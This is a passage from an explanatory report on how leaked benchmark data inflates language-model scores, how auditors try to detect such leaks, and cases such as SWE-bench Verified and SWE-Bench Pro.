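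$$L(C) \approx L_\infty + k\,C^{-\beta}.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero, so $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training on the same kind of data. The researchers fitted such a curve to models trained without the leak. A model that had trained on one copy of the test had a test loss below $L_\infty$, which is lower than the curve predicts for any amount of training on the clean text.

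This result is less dramatic than it sounds. $L_\infty$ is an extrapolation from small models, and it assumes that the curve keeps the same shape at any scale. It also applies only to that mixture of web pages, and a collection with more mathematics could have a lower limit. The models with one copy still solved almost none of the problems, so although the result is good evidence that a single copy leaves a trace in the weights, that trace was too weak to produce answers.

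### Why length protects a solution

Like any long text, a solution becomes harder to recite exactly as it gets longer. How much harder depends on the loss at each position $t$, which in the MATH experiment usually followed

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

The first tokens are the hardest to predict because several openings are possible. Later tokens are easier because the model has more of the memorised text as context. $A$ describes how large this early difficulty is, $\alpha$ how fast it fades, and $E$ the uncertainty that remains. All three depend on model size and the number of copies.

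Multiplying the token probabilities together means adding up their losses. Replacing that sum by an integral gives the probability of reciting a solution of $T$ tokens:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right).$$

In the simplest case, $A$ is zero and the formula reduces to $P \approx e^{-E(T-1)}$. If $E = 0.01$, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 99%, so it recites 100 tokens with probability 0.37 and 500 tokens with probability 0.007. The researchers distinguish three regimes, shown here with invented values.

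| Regime | Values | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decline: some uncertainty never goes away | E = 0.01, A = 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| Brittle memorisation: uncertainty fades slowly | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 17% | 1.4% |
| Lock-in: uncertainty fades quickly | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 1.5 | 84% | 83% |

In the last row, a model that gets through the opening will almost certainly reach the end. The probability of reciting a solution to the end never falls below $e^{-A/(\alpha-1)}$, or about 82% here, however long the solution is. The most heavily contaminated models were in this regime. Models trained on fewer copies were much less likely to recite long solutions than short ones.

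The formula is less reliable for the longest solutions. In the largest and most contaminated models, the loss rose again towards the end. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions were as long as 800 tokens, and the researchers think these were harder to memorise throughout. The formula also counts only exact recitation. A model that strays from the memorised wording can still reach the right answer if it has some ability of its own, and a larger model often would.

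### Temperature

How often a model recites also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the program draws it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the memorised token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the memorised token's probability to about 99%. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so a model can reproduce a long text perfectly even if it gives each correct token only a fairly high probability.

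With 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. In the formula, a temperature of $\tau$ changes $\alpha$ to roughly $\alpha/\tau$. A model with $\alpha = 0.8$ is therefore brittle at a temperature of 1 but locks in at 0.5, where its effective $\alpha$ is 1.6.

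The randomness of high-temperature sampling disrupts real problem-solving as well as recall, since a model that is solving an equation can also draw a wrong digit. The researchers therefore go too far in calling it a "truth serum". The clean models in this experiment scored almost nothing on MATH, so they had hardly any real ability for the higher temperature to damage.

A moderate temperature may also fail to prevent much of the recitation. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, drew 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a contaminated version of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7. The answers stayed close to the model's temperature-0 answer on leaked questions but varied widely on others.

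Hou and colleagues tried to recover the score the model would have had without the leak. Whenever an answer returns to the most likely path as the model writes it, their method lowers the probability of the next token on that path to match that of the second most likely token. The results came closer to those of a clean model, one without the leak, than earlier methods did, but they also show why such corrections are hard to check. If a correction leaves half the questions 10 points too easy and makes the other half 10 points too hard, the average score matches the clean model's even though the correction is wrong on every question. They therefore compare the probability of solving each question separately. This requires a clean copy of the model, which outsiders testing a commercial model do not have.

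### How fresh text dilutes a leak

All these gains shrink if the model then trains on enough other text. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies of a question raised the score by 18 points after 40 training tokens per parameter. After 300 tokens per parameter, the difference was too small to detect.

Researchers tested the effect of seeing the test on the open model OLMo-7B by adding four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then continued training on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Scores on two benchmarks returned to normal, while a gain of about 2 points remained on each of the other two. A version with about a sixth as many parameters lost the gain at the same rate relative to its size, so a larger model seems to need proportionally more fresh text to lose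 it.

Further training removes the advantage of having seen the test only if the text is fresh. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it stopped forgetting before the advantage was gone. Models remembered a question best when its copies were spread evenly through training, even better than when most of them came near the end. Copies of a benchmark from many websites would probably be spread out in this way, since developers usually shuffle their data.

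Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights during training. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ (the size of the adjustments) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the share of an early adjustment that remains after $T$ more steps is

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (1-\gamma_i \lambda).$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an adjustment is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot questions faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for models too expensive to test. They conclude that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B what it saw in the first 10%. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores the influence of early adjustments on later ones. The formula also can't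 rule out an effect from test questions that leaked into the later part of training, which is the larger part for both models.

### Post-training can bring a leak back

A model that seems to have forgotten a test may still retain some of it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four open models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens each. For one version of each model, they included five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores on these tests rose sharply and then fell, and by the end of training they were about the same as the clean models' scores.

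They then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leak, and the difference returned. The contaminated model now led by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by about 4 at most. An audit straight after pretraining would have missed this.

The individual differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so two equally good models that each get about half of them right can differ by nearly 4 points by chance. The error margins also leave out the variation between training runs. The overall result is more convincing than any one figure because the lead appeared in different models and in both mathematics and programming.

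The kind of post-training also made a difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also led, by a smaller margin, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related tests that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general from the leaked questions. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so memorising the originals might directly help a model answer them. HumanEval is better evidence because its programming problems are not edited versions of those in MBPP.

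In the MATH experiment, fine-tuning on the benchmark's official training questions sometimes lowered the test score, depending on how many copies of the test the model had seen in pretraining. A model that can recite hundreds of solutions can lose many of them, because fine-tuning changes the weights that store them. Five copies had given Kocyigit and Yildirim's models almost no visible advantage, so they had little to lose. A fall in the score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that a model has lost stored answers rather than ability.

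None of this gives a figure for a frontier model. The MATH experiment stopped at 344 million parameters, and its clean models solved almost no problems. The gains were therefore easy to attribute to the leak, but the experiment could not show how a leak combines with real ability. A model that can already do half of a solution might need only a memorised hint, such as the first step or the final answer, to do the rest, so it could benefit from far fewer than 100 copies. But it might gain less overall, because it would have solved many of the leaked problems anyway.

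### Reworded copies

The evidence is divided on whether seeing a reworded copy of a test question helps a model. In the MATH experiment, a model that had memorised the original wording got no benefit on reworded problems. *Hubble* reports that a model pretrained on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, could not answer the originals.

Fine-tuning has produced the opposite result. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), training Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K test questions raised its score on the original questions from 28.7% to 95.3%, even though the original model was shown five worked examples before each question and the retrained one was not. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports gains of up to 22 points on MuSR, a reasoning test, after training on reworded test questions.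 Scores on a comparison test did not change.

Two differences may explain the conflict. Fine-tuning concentrates on the leaked material, which in pretraining is mixed with other text. The fine-tuned models were also more capable than those in the MATH experiment, and so better able to recognise a reworded problem. Bordt and colleagues left reworded copies out of their study because they expected models as small as theirs to make little use of them. But size cannot fully explain the conflict, because *Hubble* includes models with 8 billion parameters.

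The benefit of having seen a problem carries over less well to new numbers than to new wording. *UGMathBench* (2025) contains university mathematics problems, each in several versions with different numbers. The paper fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data that included one version of the test, and raised that version's share of the data from 5% to 20%. The gap between the model's average score and the proportion of problems it solved in every version grew as the share rose, which means the model was increasingly getting a problem right with some numbers and wrong with others.

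Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions underestimates the effect of a leak when the gain carries over to the new wording. In the tests reported in *CleanScore* (2026), this comparison missed from about half to all of the effect of a planted leak.

The simple formula then needs two changes. The leaked share $c$ has to include questions that leaked only in reworded form. And $a$ now depends on the leak, because training on close variants can also raise the model's score on questions that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found this improvement on held-out questions from the same benchmark when the model was trained on about as many variants as real training data might contain.

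Some of that improvement may be ordinary learning. Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 66,000 puzzles from their own problem generator and tested it on newly generated ones. Its score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Since it had not seen any of the test puzzles, it must have learned methods that work on new cases. It improved by 28 points on easy tasks such as sorting and arithmetic, but by only 12 on the hardest, which included Sudoku and logic puzzles. Its higher score is still a poor guide to how well it would do on a kind of puzzle it had not practised.

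## How can one tell whether a model has seen a test?

Researchers who deliberately train a model on a test know what it has seen, but someone auditing another developer's model has to find out, and the methods available depend on the auditor's access. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test. An auditor who has the model's token probabilities can check whether they are suspiciously high for the published test. An auditor who has just the model's answers can only ask it for parts of the test that it could not have worked out.

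### Searching the training data

The usual method is to cut each test question into overlapping runs of $n$ words, called n-grams, and search for them in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. For GPT-4 it used random 50-character strings, although a small edit to the text can prevent a match. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words, and the developer has to decide how many must match before the question counts as leaked, and whether near matches count too. Developers make these choices differently, so one company's overlap figure is hard to compare with another's.

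Some matches are harmless. When Zhang and colleagues compared several tests with the Pile, they found leaked questions from MATH and MMLU, but also the full name of a camera lens and quotations from news stories. Another match was a stock phrase from the law school admission test that begins "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". The phrase is long enough to show up in a search for 13-word matches, but it gives away no answers.

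The search also misses copies that share the content of a question but not its wording. One task in MBPP, the set of short programming problems, is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, include code that does this, but the instruction is in Chinese, so no run of English words could match it.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a search by meaning that can find such copies. The researchers turned all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data into vectors, and found the passages closest to each test question. They then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. By this standard, 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked and every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate. The best published filter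 would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters together would have removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Most introductions to Python explain how to sort a dictionary, so a model learning the language will almost certainly meet a "duplicate" of that task. The MBPP result therefore reflects how ordinary its problems are as much as it reflects a leak. Some of the Codeforces duplicates are stronger evidence of a leak. One describes the same game as the original, in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, with the same numerical limits but in different words.

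The judge's mistakes matter too, because a single false alarm can mark a problem as contaminated. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, and its errors were independent, a clean problem compared with 100 passages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers had a second model recheck the flagged pairs to reduce this risk. Contamination could also be undercounted, because the judge missed some true duplicates and the researchers did not search 99% of the pretraining data.

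Even exact copies can get past a developer's filter. The same search found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developer had been reporting the model's score on that test and has since corrected the error.

Outsiders could discover this only because Olmo 3's data are public. Zhang and colleagues' survey found enough information to judge overlap for nine models, of which four had open training data and five had published overlap figures. Three of the nine developers supplied information only after the researchers contacted them. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a score on a public test should also report overlap, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. They proposed a shared procedure to make the figures comparable, but few developers showed interest.

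### The order test

An auditor without the training data can still check whether a model has seen a test if the order of its questions is arbitrary, as it is in many tests. A model should give the published order a higher probability than other orders only if it trained on the test file, where it may have memorised which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

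The auditor joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records the probability the model gives it. The auditor then does the same for $m$ random shuffles. If $k$ of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$. If the model had not seen the test, the published order would score highest of the 100 orders only once in 100 times. The 1 in the numerator counts the published order. Without it, a finite number of shuffles could give a p-value of zero.

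This version can never give a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the test into parts, and calculate for each part $i$

$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average } \log P(\text{shuffled order}).$$

If a model has not seen the test, the $s_i$ should average about zero. If they are consistently positive across, say, 50 parts, a t-test can give a very small p-value with a few dozen shuffles of each part.

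To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted tests. For a 1,000-question test that appeared ten times in the data, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. The method missed all three tests that appeared only once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further trials, it detected some tests that appeared twice and became reliable at around four copies.

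Oren and colleagues then audited four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. Their lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the easier part of ARC, a science test. But this was one of 28 p-values they calculated for these models, not counting those for MMLU, which they analysed separately. The chance that at least one of 28 would be that low by luck is $1 - 0.999^{28}$, or about 3%. They advise treating the Mistral result with caution.

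The order test gives false alarms when the order is not arbitrary. If a test keeps questions about the same passage together, for example, a model that has never seen it may still assign the published order a higher probability, because each question makes the next more predictable. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and the order test flagged 14 of them in two models that could not have seen them. GPT-2 is older than MMLU, and the other model had trained only on medical papers.

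*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and, with a strict threshold of 0.001, flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. This result is hard to interpret because, if some of the benchmarks have a natural order, the test could have flagged models that had not been trained on them. The base Gemma result is some evidence against this explanation, since a natural order should have affected that model too. The fine-tuned version of Gemma was flagged, so its fine-tuning data may have included the benchmarks.

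The method detects a test only if it entered the training data as a file, in its published order. It will miss questions that were reworded or that arrived one at a time from different websites. It also requires the probability that the model assigns to a text the auditor supplies, which a chat interface does not show.

### Membership inference

Membership inference would let an auditor check each question separately. The simplest method measures the model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them. Other methods therefore compare the loss with a second model's loss, the loss on slightly altered copies, or how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

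Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher membership score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The AUC stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code.

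Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models had trained on a huge collection of text about once, so most passages left little trace. The unseen texts also partly overlapped with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in it. The methods also confidently classified slightly altered training texts as unseen, so an auditor could miss a leaked question with a few changed words.

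Earlier studies had reported better results, but they compared texts from before a model's knowledge cutoff with texts from after it. A method can tell these apart by recognising newer topics. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work in which a classifier did well on such comparisons without using the model.

The methods Duan and colleagues tested used little computation, so a stronger method might have succeeded. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained most of these in groups of 128, with each model trained on a random half of a dataset. For any text, they could then check whether the target model's loss was more like that of models that had trained on the text or models that had not.

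Even this method reached an AUC of at most 0.699 when the target model had trained once on the recommended amount of text. That was for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC was 0.553 for the largest model. Training a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times raised the AUC to 0.797, so the method works better on repeated texts. For many individual texts, the verdict could change if the target model were trained on the same data in a different random order.

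Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs of membership. Only 713 had been in the training data, so the method was wrong about almost three in ten. The model did not reproduce any of the 713. The easiest one to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reproduced per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A signal too weak to show whether a model has seen one question may still be useful for a whole test. Suppose a method flags 50% of unseen questions and 55% of seen ones. If a model has seen all of a 1,000-question test, the method should flag about 550 questions instead of 500. Chance would typically move the total by about 16, so a difference of 50 would stand out. But the auditor needs a set of similar unseen questions to establish the 50% rate. If those questions are slightly easier, or about newer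 topics, the difference could appear even if the model hasn't seen the test. Braun points out that most benchmarks have no such matching set.

Braun looked for evidence inside the model instead, training a simple classifier on its internal signals to separate test questions from similar unseen texts. One result looked significant at first, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in correcting for differences between the two sets. The final procedure found no contamination in any of the models, even those deliberately contaminated.

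### Asking the model to restore part of a question

If an auditor can only query the model, the simplest check is to name the benchmark, give the start of one of its questions and ask for the rest. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, unless the wording is predictable. However, the check is easy to defeat. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data. The check can also miss leaked questions, because a leak can raise a model's multiple-choice score long before the model can recite the questions.

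In 2024, Deng and colleagues proposed a check for multiple-choice tests. The auditor deletes one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct and asks it to restore the missing text. Someone who knows the subject can choose the right answer but should have trouble guessing the wrong answers the examiner wrote.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this check in a wider audit of six models. They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this standard. For a second experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 other MMLU questions. One version paraphrased the question, and another described people or things indirectly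 instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

Finally, they deleted a wrong option and, in a separate test, a word from each of the 513 questions, and asked the models to restore what was missing. They flagged a question if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorised most of them.

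| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, indirect wording | Option restored exactly | Word restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 57.8% |

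That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance of guessing a deleted word at 0.002%, which assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. But anyone who knows some biology can fill the gap in "Which part of a plant cell carries out ____?" Missing options can be predictable too. If three of the options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", the fourth is obvious. The audit should have compared these results with how often the same models restore words and options in new questions of the same kind, but it included no new questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, recommends that every contamination audit include an analysis of false positives.

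The fall in accuracy after rewriting has the same weakness. The model has to identify the person or thing from an indirect description before it can answer, so accuracy might fall just as much on questions no model had seen. The size of the fall is also unclear. Average accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% in the breakdown by model but 66.0% in the breakdown by subject, although both should cover the same answers. The average fall is therefore either 7.0 or 11.5 percentage points.

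The audit's estimate that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores is not a measurement at all. Reddy M and Karmakar multiplied the average accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4:

$$0.74 \times 0.138 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04.$$

The researchers did not compare the models' accuracy on the questions found online with their accuracy on the rest. The web search also shows only that a question is online, not that it was in any model's training data. The figures for single subjects are even rougher. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, comes from six questions out of nine.

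The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a technical fault. The model restored no option exactly but came close on 76.6% of them, more than any other model, and its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to "distributed memorization", in which the model stores the meaning of the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the scoring program may have parsed its replies incorrectly. A long reply would almost never match an option exactly, but it could easily contain half of the option's words.

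Reddy M and Karmakar also argue that their three experiments support one another because they agree on which subjects are most contaminated. The web search and the restoration test both rank science and mathematics first and the humanities last. But the rewriting experiment gives a different order. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, though ethics belongs to the humanities, and it fell by only 5.1 points in mathematics. The results for individual models are also inconsistent, since GPT-4o restored the most deleted words but lost no accuracy on the indirect versions.

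The audit's best evidence is that five models restored between 13% and 21% of the wrong options exactly. Some of these options were probably too arbitrary to guess. An auditor could find out how many by repeating the test on newly written questions and subtracting the rate of exact matches on those.

### Canary strings

The identifying code that GPT-4 had memorised from BIG-bench was a canary string, a long random marker that a benchmark's designers put in every file and that appears nowhere else. If a model outputs the marker, outsiders know that its developer failed to filter out every document containing it. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal digits has $16^{32}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible values, so no model could guess it.

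The marker protects a test only if it stays attached to the questions. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will probably leave the marker out, and anyone who wants to train on the test can delete it. The material the designers used to build the test won't contain it either. A web page may also quote the marker without including any questions, which could cause a false alarm.

Designers also have to add the marker before they release the test, because they can't add it to copies that others have already made. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. In a worked example, they recommend adding a canary string to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and keeping some questions private. Private questions can't leak through web scraping, but outsiders can't check their quality and have to trust whoever holds them.

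### From exposure to the score

If a model recites a test's canary string or an arbitrary wrong option, that is good evidence that it has seen part of the test. If it doesn't recite them, that is much weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the test. The order test failed to detect tests that a model had seen once, and Braun's classifier missed deliberate contamination.

Showing that a model has seen a test also doesn't establish how much this affected its score. A model can recite the BIG-bench marker without having stored any answers, and it may be able to solve a problem even if it has stored the answer. ZebraLogic is an unusually clear case because researchers could see the data for each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. In the stage before reinforcement learning, where they found no copies of test questions, the score rose from 18% to 28.4%. It then rose to 32.9% during reinforcement learning,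 when the data contained about half of the test word for word. The researchers think the copies probably caused this second rise.

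## Have leaked tests distorted the reported progress of leading models?

Leaks have distorted some widely quoted scores, but nobody has shown that they explain most of the progress those scores were meant to measure. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when releasing new models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, reported that leading models had memorised some of the answers.

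### SWE-bench Verified

Each task starts from a bug report or feature request for one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model receives the report and the project's code from before a programmer dealt with it, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model solves the task only if every test passes. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many vague or unfairly graded tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500.

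The bug reports, code and programmers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a developer that trains on open-source code can easily train on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, tests and real fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have memorised. A judge model rated the evidence of contamination in each reply from "none" to "strong", and a second judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

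All three models reproduced the real fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. One task involved a bug that let Django accept usernames with a line break at the end. Django checked each username against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The real fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID, but it named the right file, wrote out the old and new patterns and gave the line numbers of the change, details it could not have worked out from an ID.

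OpenAI's other two published examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. It had been given a hint that the function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and a competent programmer could guess most of the fix from that. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the real fix deleted those lines. They were in the older public version of the program, so Claude could have memorised them without seeing the fix.

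OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in which people revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code. Every model they checked reproduced part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. Some of these replies may have been good guesses, since the models saw more of the report with each round.

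### Remembered fixes and faulty tasks

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It had audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description left out. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

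A model that has memorised the fix can supply details that the task description omits. One Django task requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct work, while memorisation raises it, and the overall score does not show which effect is larger.

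The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test. In the previous six months, the best reported score had risen by about the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 30 tasks. Memory could account for a gain of that size. However, OpenAI did not show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, or that earlier models had failed them.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much models relied on familiar material by disguising the projects. They renamed files and functions (`QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour, and reworded the bug report. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the models tested, and renaming caused the largest drop. The same changes did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so they probably did not make the work itself much harder.

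But a model, like an experienced programmer, can know Django well without remembering a particular fix. After the renaming, the models spent most of their extra steps searching for the right part of the code, as they would whether they had memorised the fixes or only knew the software well. The fall of 6 to 14 points therefore combines the effects of leaked answers and ordinary knowledge of well-known software.

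OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, saying that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The evidence is strong enough to justify dropping the test as a way to rank the best models, whose scores differ by a few points. It is weaker support for OpenAI's broader claim that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming, because the company never measured how much of the gain came from memorisation.

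### A harder test with its own faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test from the data company Scale AI, on which models scored much lower. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports a best result of 43.6% on the public tasks. The new tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between the scores does not measure contamination. The average fix in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines in four files, and Scale AI left out tasks with very small fixes. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

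The software that lets a model read files and run commands also affects its score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that on the same tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% with a bare command-line program and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex. A smaller version of the model solved 38.3% with the bare program and 50.7% with Codex. A fair estimate of contamination would need leaked and unleaked tasks of equal difficulty, with the same software for both.

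Deng and colleagues divided their test in a way that could eventually help show whether leaks have raised scores. It has 731 public tasks, 858 private tasks from similar projects, and 276 tasks from the private code of startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startup tasks. Leaks might explain part of this gap, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of working with company code, and either cause would produce a gap in this direction. Comparing the public tasks with the 858 similar private ones would be a better test, but the paper reports no scores for the private set.

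When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it found rarer and milder signs of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix. Faulty tasks were a bigger problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the new test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and software engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

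The best model must have passed some of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%. By the lower count, about 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The other 170 had misleading or incomplete descriptions, or tests that could reject a correct solution. A model that failed all 170 could pass at most 561 tasks, but a score of 80.3% means about 587, so the best model passed at least 26 of the 170. It may have remembered the fixes, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`, or it may have guessed the missing details from nearby code. The reviewers could also have been too strict about some tasks.

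### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

Leaked tests can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. This seemed to mean that a model could get better at mathematics without being told which answers were right. However, Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

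Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the tests. They gave two models the first 60% of each question from tests including MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, and counted how often each model completed the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
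| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

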